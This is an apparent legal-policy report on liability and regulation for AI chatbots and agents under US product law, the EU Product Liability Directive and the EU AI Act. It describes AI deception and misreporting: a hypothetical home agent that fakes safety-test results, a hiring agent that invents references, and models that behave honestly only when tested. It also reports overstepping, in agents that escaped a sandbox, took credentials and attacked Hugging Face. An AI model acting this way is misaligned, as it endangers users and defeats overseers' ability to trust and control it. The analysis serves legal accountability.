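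California courts reserve the consumer-expectations test for products that ordinary people can judge from experience. Jurors can tell without an expert that a chatbot shouldn't encourage a teenager to die, but they may find it harder to say how often it should catch veiled hints in a long role-play. The test could also protect users less as they learn to expect flattery and mistakes from chatbots.

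National Law Review doubts that language models fit the risk-utility test, because no programmer wrote the sentence that did the harm. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how little developers know about why a model chooses particular words. But a plaintiff can point to a filter that would have blocked the sentence, or a rule that would have ended the conversation, without explaining why the model produced it. The company can answer that the same filter would cut off novelists and people who only want comfort, and a court has to count that against the filter.

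Suppose that a company could add a safeguard to its chatbot for $2 million, and that this would cut the chance of a $50 million harm from 5 percent to 2 percent. On average, the safeguard saves

(0.05 − 0.02) × $50 million = $1.5 million.

If a safeguard costs more than it would save, the risk-utility test allows the company to leave it out. If the chatbot then causes $50 million in harm, the victims get nothing under that test. Under strict vicarious liability, the company would owe them the full $50 million, however careful it had been.

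Suppose the safeguard costs $1 million. Leaving it out is a defect because it would have saved more than it cost. The victims must also show that it would probably have prevented their injury. It prevents three in five such harms, so there is a 60 percent chance that it would have prevented theirs, which is just enough in a civil case.

| If the harm happens | Company pays under risk-utility | Company pays under strict vicarious liability |
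|---|---|---|
| $2 million safeguard left out | Nothing | $50 million |
| $1 million safeguard left out | $50 million | $50 million |
| $1 million safeguard installed | Nothing | $50 million |

Strict vicarious liability does not make the chatbot safer in this example. Without the $2 million safeguard, the company would pay $2.5 million in damages on average. With it, the company would pay $2 million for the safeguard and an average of $1 million in damages, or $3 million in total, so it would still leave the safeguard out. It would install the $1 million version under either rule. The choice of rule determines whether the victims or the company bear the remaining harm.

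The rules give companies different incentives when outsiders don't know that a safeguard is possible. Under risk-utility, victims must usually identify the safeguard before a court can blame the company for omitting it. Under strict vicarious liability, the company pays whether or not victims identify one, so it has a reason to look for cheap safeguards itself. Victims would still have to show that the chatbot did something that would have been wrongful in a human employee. Under the consumer-expectations test, victims could win even in the $2 million case, because that test ignores the safeguard's cost.

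### How companies defend themselves

The argument that software is a service has a mixed record in social media cases. National Law Review contrasts two 2023 rulings, *Jacobs v. Meta*, in which a California judge dismissed a design claim, reasoning that Facebook was more like a service, and a decision by a federal judge in the same state who examined each feature of several platforms separately. In *Social Media Cases*, Kuhl (2023) in Los Angeles rejected product liability claims against social media companies but let the plaintiffs sue for negligence. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc*, McLaughlin (2023) allowed a strict liability claim over the Uber app, but only because she had to accept the allegation that the app was a product. These trial court rulings don't bind Schulman.

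OpenAI might gain less than it hopes from arguing that ChatGPT is a service. The families could still sue for negligence, although they would lose the consumer-expectations test and the California rule that makes the company justify its design. Courts might also compare ChatGPT with people who provide services. A court judges a counselor by what a reasonable counselor would have said, and applying that standard to ChatGPT would be a version of the agent frame. Congress could settle the question by passing the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products.

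Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But the company had mostly compared Characters to video games and social media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", and she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that they were. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) says she got this wrong, and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis "cursory". They have a point, since readers can get ideas from a text whoever or whatever wrote it. A ruling that the output is speech would still not end every case, because a duty to check ages or show a hotline restricts what a chatbot can tell adults much less than a ban on certain topics would.

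Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. Social media companies have used it successfully, but a chatbot's developer has a weaker claim to it because its own model composes the answers. A custom Character, for which a user supplies a name and a description, is probably the closest case to ordinary user content, but Garcia alleged that even a custom Character's behavior came mainly from the company's programming and training data. Character Technologies relied mainly on the service and speech arguments in its motion, so Conway's ruling offers little guidance on Section 230.

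Companies can also blame the user. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the death, unless the defendant had a duty to protect the person or had left them unable to control themselves. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT and wrote that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Under product law, however, companies should plan for foreseeable misuse, and in California a user's fault normally reduces the damages instead of defeating the claim. The defense seems weakest when the chatbot encouraged the act that the company blames on the user. Conway allowed Garcia's wrongful death claim to proceed, but it never reached a jury.

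OpenAI's position is stronger when the user hurts someone else. A woman suing the company in federal court in Florida says ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. American law seldom makes one person responsible for another's crime. California made an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), which requires therapists to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens.

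When a user types a threat and no human at OpenAI reads it, a court using the agent frame could treat what the chatbot "knew" as OpenAI's knowledge, as it would if a receptionist had taken the message. Under the defect frame, the court would instead decide whether OpenAI should have built in a way to detect threats and alert someone, regardless of what the company knew.

### Deceptive output and deceptive marketing

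The main advantage of the product theory in cases of deceptive output is that plaintiffs don't have to prove what the chatbot knew or meant. Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing him over to a human, then continued the conversation itself. To prove fraud, they would have to show that someone knew the message was false. For a design defect claim, they can instead argue that a safety feature displayed a message about a transfer it could not make, and that OpenAI could have made the transfer work or removed the message. This argument also helps with Conway's distinction, because the alleged defect includes the missing transfer as well as the false message.

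The theory also covers flattery, which is often too vague to count as fraud. A court would have trouble deciding whether it was false to tell Lines that he might have a spiritual calling. It can more easily decide whether a product that generates such statements for people in a manic episode is unreasonably dangerous.

Product liability works less well for false information. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. OpenAI could compare the advice to the mushroom encyclopedia. Negligent misrepresentation may suit the pastor better. The tribunal in the Air Canada case applied it to a lost refund, and American law has a version for false information that leads to physical injury. The claim would also suit people who lose only money, such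 as from a chatbot's bad tax advice.

Proving reasonable reliance is the difficult part, because chatbot companies warn users about mistakes. The radio host Mark Walters faced a related problem when he sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely described him as a party to a lawsuit. *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (Thyagarajan, 2025) reports that a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. One of her reasons was that OpenAI's warnings would have kept a reasonable reader from taking the output as fact.

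A company's advertising can undercut its warnings. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general accused OpenAI in *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global* of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither. The complaint quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promoting GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket." Florida is suing both the company and Altman for deceptive and unfair practices and public nuisance, and is seeking an injunction.

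On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, with long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is again that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and they cite its chatbot's flattery and imitated emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users.

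These suits largely avoid the argument over whether ChatGPT is a product, because consumer protection law generally covers both goods and services. The central statements came from OpenAI's own staff and advertising, so a court doesn't have to decide what a chatbot intended. In Florida, the usual test is whether a practice was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, which doesn't require proof that the company meant to deceive.

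This approach is weak because it punishes the company's deception rather than the model's. A developer that disclosed that its purchasing agent invents quotes would have a good defense against a false advertising claim, but the agent would still deceive flour mills.

In the October suits, the states also warn of "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or deceive their own users, and they cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face. If OpenAI promised consumers safety that it knew it could not deliver, it may not matter that most of the July agents ran on a model it never sold. But the states would still have to connect the behavior of a research model to promises about ChatGPT. Iowa also brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

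## Europe's revised Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product, so European judges will not have to decide whether ChatGPT is one. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that companies first supply or use in the EU after December 8, 2026. Liability is strict, so victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault.

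The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the Council's printing of the text, includes all 64 recitals, which help courts interpret the articles. The recitals confirm that software includes AI systems, that it can run in the cloud or be supplied as a service, and that an AI developer is a manufacturer. OpenAI's argument in California that ChatGPT is a service would therefore fail in Europe.

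Information, however, is still not a product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when it meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A developer who compared a chatbot's bad medical advice to that column would seem to have a weak argument, because under the directive's recitals software can cause damage "through its execution", and a chatbot's advice is generated by running software. No court has yet ruled on the point under the new directive.

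### Which countries have passed it into law

The directive binds the member states, which had until December 9, 2026 to transpose it into national law. If a state is late, victims generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

Many member states were going to be late in transposing the directive. In late summer 2026, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had finished, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve others had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's Bundestag scheduled a vote for October 8 (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the bill passed, according to the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*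 (2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by December 4, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky 2026).

A chatbot that was already on the market on December 8 stays under the 1985 rules, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether those rules cover software. A big enough update could bring the chatbot under the new rules, because the recitals treat a substantially modified product as new, even when the modification comes from an AI system's continuous learning.

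### Who can claim, and for what

Only human beings have a right to compensation, though an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim. The victim doesn't have to be the product's buyer or user. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, with exceptions that are important for AI.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or a medically recognized psychological illness after conversations with a chatbot | Yes |
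| Family photos that an agent deletes | Yes, unless the owner can get them back for free |
| A freelancer's laptop, used for work and leisure, that an agent ruins | Yes |
| Client files on the same laptop | No, because the freelancer uses them for work |
| A refund lost through a chatbot's false answer, as in the Air Canada case | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Discrimination by hiring software, as alleged against Workday | No |
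| A leak of private messages | No, but data protection law may apply |

The directive's rules are generous to victims for the losses it covers. Januschewsky notes that the old €500 deductible for property damage disappears, and national law may not cap what a manufacturer owes. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer even if another company built it. The directive bars that company from contracting out of its liability to victims, but only for covered losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear their AI agent's losses. Those losses are purely financial, which the directive doesn't cover, so it doesn't forbid such a term.

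The flour mill would get nothing either. Even if the miller were a sole trader, and so counted as a natural person, the claim would fail because the false quote caused only financial loss.

### What counts as a defect

A household example fits the directive better. Suppose a family in Hamburg has an AI agent that runs the house. Once a month the agent has to test the carbon monoxide alarm and report the result. The test is slow and often fails to start, so the agent stops running it and makes up passing results. The alarm's sensor fails, the boiler leaks carbon monoxide, and the mother is hospitalized.

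Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer who designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The developer therefore can't defend itself by pointing out that nobody programmed the agent to lie. The court only has to decide whether the public is entitled to expect a home agent's safety reports to be true.

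Under the directive's recitals, a developer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, so a warning in the terms of service about occasional false reports would do little to protect it. This is stricter than Herbosch's view, under which a clear warning shifts much of the blame to the deployer. The standard is also the safety people are entitled to expect, so it should not fall as users get used to chatbots that make things up.

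Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a family could not prove a defect just by showing that a competitor's agent reports honestly. But a court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If one family proves that a model reports safety checks it never ran, the next family to bring a claim over that model should have a much easier case.

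### Control and knowledge of the risk

The words "entitled to expect" give judges a lot of discretion. If they find a defect almost whenever an AI system hurts someone, the directive comes close to pure strict liability. If they require the victim to identify a specific design flaw, it works more like negligence, much as the American risk-utility test does. On one economic argument, the choice should depend on who can control the risk and who knows about it.

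Suppose the home agent costs €100 a year to supply and is worth €120 to a typical family. It causes an average of €30 of harm a year, but families believe it causes only €5. If the developer isn't liable, families buy the agent because they think its total cost is €105, when it is actually €130. A €10 safeguard would reduce the average harm to €8, but families would pay at most €5 for it, so the developer leaves it out.

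If the developer is liable, it faces a cost of €130 without the safeguard and €118 with it, so it installs the safeguard and charges €118. Families still buy the agent. Liability makes up for families not knowing the true risk. If they had known it, they would have demanded the safeguard themselves, and the liability rule would have mattered much less.

Making the developer pay for all harm also gives users less reason to be careful. Users should have a reason to prevent accidents when they easily can, for example by reading a payment request before approving it. The defect requirement gives them one because they bear the losses from products that are not defective, and the rule that courts may reduce compensation when the victim was at fault gives them another.

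Autonomous agents take control away from users, but developers don't gain all of it, because they can't predict everything a trained model will do. They do decide how to train the model, how long to test it and when to update it. The case against developers is stronger when an agent deceives its user. The mother in Hamburg could have tested the alarm in a minute, but she had no reason to, because the agent had told her it worked. A user who is lied to about a risk lacks the knowledge needed to control that risk, so on this reasoning courts should be quick to find a defect. The main objection is that heavier liability raises prices and could slow the adoption of AI systems that are safer than the people they replace.

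### Getting the evidence, and doing without it

The family knows almost nothing about how the agent works. Under Article 9, once they have presented enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The agent's monthly reports and the alarm's memory, which shows no tests, would probably be enough. The family could then ask for the agent's activity records, the developer's safety tests and complaints from other households. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the developer to present technical material in an understandable form.

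This disclosure duty is a large change in countries where litigants see little of each other's files. Reed Smith cites Belgium, whose government accepts that the duty goes beyond existing law. The firm also warns companies that in many member states the duty could reach advice from their in-house lawyers. However, the recitals mention a defendant having to create documents only by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. They don't mention new experiments, so the family might have to pay its own expert to test the agent.

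The directive then lets courts presume facts that the victim can't prove, unless the developer rebuts them. They must presume a defect in three situations:

- The developer fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. The recitals include a product that lacks the logging the law requires.
- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use, like a glass bottle that explodes.

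Once a defect is established, courts presume that it caused the harm if that kind of harm typically follows from such a defect. For example, carbon monoxide poisoning is a harm one would expect when nobody has tested the alarm.

A further presumption covers cases that are too complex for the victim to prove. If the family would face excessive difficulties even after disclosure, it only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. Suppose a national court normally requires about 90 percent certainty. The developer argues that a faulty sensor sent the agent false passes, and the family can show only a 60 percent probability that the agent invented them. The family would lose under the ordinary standard but should win under the presumption, unless the developer produces stronger evidence. The directive doesn't attach a percentage to "likely", however. Recital 48 lists machine learning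 as an example of complex technology, and claimants don't have to explain how an AI system's features make their case difficult. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make the presumption even easier to use. Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows that, because it mostly forbids states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules.

This may be the most useful presumption against a deceptive model. A court can order the developer to disclose the agent's records, but the agent may have falsified them, as some of the July agents did. A family whose only evidence comes from an agent that lies has a good argument that proving its case in the ordinary way is excessively difficult.

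### Defects that appear after the sale

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market, but it can't use this defense for software under its control. Being able to supply updates counts as control, so a developer that runs its model in the cloud keeps control for as long as the service lasts.

Suppose the Hamburg agent reported its results accurately when the family bought it, but began inventing them in March, after an update trained it to finish chores faster. The developer is still liable. It would also be liable if the agent had learned to invent results while in the family's home, because the recitals extend the rule to machine-learning algorithms that the manufacturer controls. The developer is also liable if it fails to supply an update needed to keep the agent safe, even though the directive doesn't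 require anyone to issue updates. If the family ignored an update that would have prevented the accident, a court could reduce the family's compensation.

The rule is weaker for models that people download. A developer that can no longer change the copies in users' hands may argue that the defect arose after it lost control. A company that substantially modifies the model and puts it on the market becomes a manufacturer. Free open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. A company that builds such a model into a product is liable for the model's defects, but the volunteers who wrote it are not.

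### The development-risk defense

The most important defense for AI developers frees a manufacturer from liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, whether or not the developer had read it. In *Commission v United Kingdom*, a 1997 case about the old directive, an adviser to the Court of Justice gave the example of a study by a researcher in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a local journal, which a manufacturer might be excused for missing because it was not readily accessible.

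A manufacturer could hardly be excused for missing the research on deceptive AI. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, described in 2019 how a model might behave well during training in order to pursue other goals later. By the fall of 2026, Andon Labs had published its tests of models that lied to suppliers, and METR had reported on agents that falsified their records. The new directive covers only products that reach the market after those publications.

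The developer's best answer is that it can know about a type of defect without being able to find it in a given model. Courts have considered this argument in cases about infected blood. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients in England had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when doctors knew that some blood carried the virus but had no test to show which. The judge rejected the defense because the risk was known. Two years earlier, an Amsterdam court accepted the defense in an HIV case where the donor had given blood too soon after infection for any test to detect the virus.

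A model that behaves honestly whenever it recognizes a test resembles that blood, because the danger is known but nobody can rule it out in a particular case. If courts follow the English decision, the defense fails. The developer could reply that the blood cases concerned a few bad bags in a sound supply, whereas a disposition hidden in a new model is a flaw in the whole design, more like an unknown side effect of a new drug. That argument is reasonable for a new kind of concealment that defeats every published detection method, but it is weak for the Hamburg agent. Comparing the agent's reports with the alarm's memory would have exposed the flaw, and models that invent results to finish a task are already a familiar problem.

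Under the recitals, the relevant knowledge covers the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product. If, two years after release, researchers find a way to detect the behavior, a developer that still runs the model can't rely on the behavior having been undetectable at launch.

Countries can also restrict the defense. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A state could abolish it for AI systems too, if it notified the Commission first and showed that doing so was proportionate and served the public interest.

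### Why Hugging Face would probably get nothing

The new directive does not apply to the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which happened too early, and it would hardly help the company if the same attack happened in 2027. The directive gives companies no right to compensation. It also does not cover data and equipment used for professional purposes, as Hugging Face's are, or the cost of responding to an attack, which made up most of the company's loss.

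OpenAI would have a further defense because it never released the research model that most of the agents ran on. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The second condition could matter even for an unreleased model, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use, and putting into service means the first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. If a developer ran such a test at a data center in Dublin, a victim could argue that it had put the model into service there. It is uncertain whether an internal test counts as use, and a test in the United States would not qualify. The defense might not apply to the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, but Hugging Face would still be a business claiming business losses, which the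 directive does not cover.

A private person could have a stronger claim. If escaped agents wiped family photos that someone in Hamburg kept on a hacked server, the directive would cover that kind of loss, and the dispute would be about whether the model was ever on the market or in service. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of the European Parliament think neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when big AI companies' experiments cause harm.

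### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission had planned a second law for fault-based claims, the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in September 2022 on the same day as the revised product rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that someone had breached a duty of care, and it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced what the AI system did, the court could have presumed causation unless the defendant rebutted it. Companies as well as individuals could have used these rules.

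Parliament's consumer protection committee called the proposed AI liability directive premature and unnecessary, while a study for Parliament recommended widening it to cover software in general. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reports. It formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. Two months later Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

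The proposal would have helped Hugging Face only a little. Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, and Hugging Face would still have had to prove that OpenAI was careless. The presumption could then have helped it link a careless decision, such as restarting the test on July 7, to the agents' behavior a few days later.

Fault claims over AI now depend on national tort law (Baker McKenzie, 2026), which therefore governs business losses, purely financial losses, harm caused by careless deployers and most harm from unreleased models. The results could differ widely between countries. French law compensates almost any loss that someone's fault causes, including a purely financial one, so Hugging Face could seek its investigation costs without proving that anyone meant to break in. The main German provision protects listed interests, such as health and property, but not money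 alone. German courts do protect a running business against direct interference, which might cover an intrusion, but such a claim is less certain.

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, went further and proposed strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible for each. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*, the study found both the revised directive and the withdrawn proposal inadequate for such systems. With a single defendant, victims would not have to work out who in the supply chain was to blame. But the study uses the definition of "high-risk" in the EU's AI Act, which mostly covers uses such as hiring and medical devices, so an experimental model in a hacking test might fall outside the scheme.

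The argument resumed in Parliament in October 2026. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the withdrawal on reluctant national governments and pointed to the AI Act and the revised directive. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, objects that the Act's fines punish companies but compensate no one. Arba Kokalari, of the center-right, thinks the existing rules are enough.

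Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. She also wants a liability law that covers the testing and development of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). This demand goes further than her comparison, because product liability doesn't normally cover a prototype charger that never left the laboratory.

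## Duties to test, report and contain: the EU AI Act and California's frontier AI law

Liability law applies after an injury or loss. The AI Act, which Síkela offered as part of Europe's answer, applies earlier. It requires companies to test and monitor AI systems, and authorities can fine a company or take its system off the market before anyone is harmed. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), places lighter duties on the developers of the largest models. Both are familiar kinds of safety law, but parts of the European rules and of SB 53 describe an AI model roughly as a company might describe an employee it doesn't trust.

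### A product law that mentions autonomy

The EU built the AI Act on the same plan as its rules for toys, lifts and medical devices. The text, as recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws (*EU AI Act*, 2024), uses the vocabulary of goods throughout. Providers place systems "on the market", and high-risk systems need a conformity assessment and the CE mark, which those other products also carry. Article 79, on dangerous AI systems, takes its central concept, the "product presenting a risk", from the EU's general regulation on market surveillance.

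The definition of an AI system reads less like a description of goods. The system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and it infers how to produce output for "explicit or implicit objectives". An implicit objective could be one that a model picked up in training and that nobody wrote down, such as the purchasing agent's pursuit of low prices over honesty.

Autonomy brings software within the Act but matters little after that, because most duties depend on what a system is for. A program that filters job applications is generally high-risk, however simple it is. The bakery's purchasing agent negotiates and places orders unsupervised, but buying flour is not on the list of high-risk uses. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) would give autonomy more weight, at least for liability. It sorts AI agents into five levels of autonomy and shifts responsibility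 from the user to the developer as the level rises. This approach is modeled on British law on self-driving cars, under which the person in the driver's seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself.

The Act also has no term for misbehavior by the system itself. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as the result of human behavior or of interaction with other systems, and a "serious incident" as an "incident or malfunctioning" with grave consequences. If an AI system lies to finish its task, these terms cover the lie only if it counts as a malfunction.

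### What the provider of a high-risk system must do

Suppose a hospital group in Lyon buys an AI agent that screens applicants for nursing jobs. The agent is supposed to contact each applicant's former employers. Many don't reply, so the agent sometimes reports a conversation that never took place. The EU AI Act treats hiring as a high-risk use, so the agent's provider must meet the Act's full set of duties.

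Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system before release against thresholds set in advance. One threshold might be no more than one invented reference in 10,000 applications. To be 95 percent confident of meeting it, the provider would need to test about 30,000 applications and find no invented references. Even then, the result assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use.

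Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it. The hospital's recruiter must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its decisions and halt it with a stop button or something similar. But she knows only what the agent tells her about the references, so she has no reason to halt it. The article mentions automation bias, people's tendency to trust machines too much, but that treats the problem as a weakness in the recruiter. A provider trying to guard against deception would show her the original emails beside the agent's summary.

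Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. These systems must cope with errors and faults, and they must resist third parties who try to change their behavior, for example by corrupting their training data. The article covers no other kind of attacker. An agent that falsifies its own reports would probably violate the accuracy requirement, just as a system that misreports because of a fault would.

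If the provider has reason to think that the agent breaks these rules, Article 20 requires it to immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall the agent, and to tell the hospital. The Act defines recall broadly enough to include switching off a system remotely, so a provider can recall software that never leaves its servers.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A nurse who loses a job over an invented bad reference could argue that the agent processed false personal data about her, and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. If she were right, the provider would have to report what happened to her, but it would not have to report the agent's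 deception of the recruiter if the deception had no such result.

The article also requires the provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This is useful when a model has lied, because retraining it might remove the behavior that investigators need to study.

Authorities can also act on their own initiative. Under Article 79, a national authority that has good reason to think an AI system is dangerous must examine it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days, and can impose the measure itself if the provider does nothing. Article 82 gives authorities similar powers over a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, so a provider could lose the right to sell an agent that passed all its tests.

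For many systems, the authority will be the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises advanced AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, makes the office the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office would supervise the Lyon agent if OpenAI sold it, but a French authority would be responsible if a French start-up had built it on OpenAI's model.

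The AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, demand access to a system and an explanation of it, and order the company to keep its data. Investigators could then compare an agent's account of its actions with records the agent did not write. A company that ignores an order faces a penalty of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, the maximum is €5 million a day.

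### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on general-purpose models, for which the Act has separate rules. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must:

- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests that try to make it misbehave;
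- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its hardware against attack.

The article is short, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. Independent experts drafted the Code, the Commission published it in July 2025, and companies including OpenAI have signed it. Following the Code helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but the European Parliament and Council stress that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

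The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess every covered model for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The chapter describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it lists deception as one possible source.

Companies have to examine a model's capabilities and also what it tends to do, which the Code calls its propensities. The relevant capabilities include deceiving people, evading human oversight and recognizing an evaluation. The propensities include misalignment with human intent, collusion with other AI systems, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the model's position would have. That standard comes from the agent frame and is close to what O'Keefe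 and colleagues propose for law-following AI, but the Code uses it as something to measure in a product.

The Code's security measures also mix the two frames. To guard against insiders who might steal a model's parameters, companies are to check the backgrounds of their staff and sandbox their models, which might copy themselves out. These measures protect the developer's property, but the July agents took other people's credentials and code, a danger that falls under the Code's rules on offensive hacking and loss of control.

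Signatories must also decide in advance how much risk they will accept. They may continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, according to the Code as quoted in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). If this condition applied to OpenAI's July test, restarting it on July 7 without a new assessment would be hard to defend, because agents had just taken control of an internal service.

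The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents resemble those in Article 73, but it also gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI learned of its part in the intrusion on July 20, so its report to the AI Office would have been due by July 25. The case for a report seems strong at least for the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. These were about 5 percent of the total. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

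### Which European duties apply in December 2026

The duties in the Lyon example were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative or deceptive AI techniques that cause significant harm (Article 5) | February 2, 2025 |
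| Duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) | August 2, 2025, or August 2, 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | August 2, 2026 |
| Power to order the withdrawal or recall of dangerous AI systems (Article 79) | August 2, 2026 |
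| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

Article 73 already formally applies, but only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Few if any providers can therefore have a duty to report under it yet. Authorities likewise have little basis for objecting to a system under Article 79 if it has no requirements to meet.

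The Lyon agent might escape the high-risk duties even after December 2027. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the European Parliament and Council explain that one unit sold in time also exempts later units of the same type. This rule is easy to apply to an X-ray machine, but a provider that updates its agent every month will have to decide which updates are significant design changes, and it has an incentive to call each one minor.

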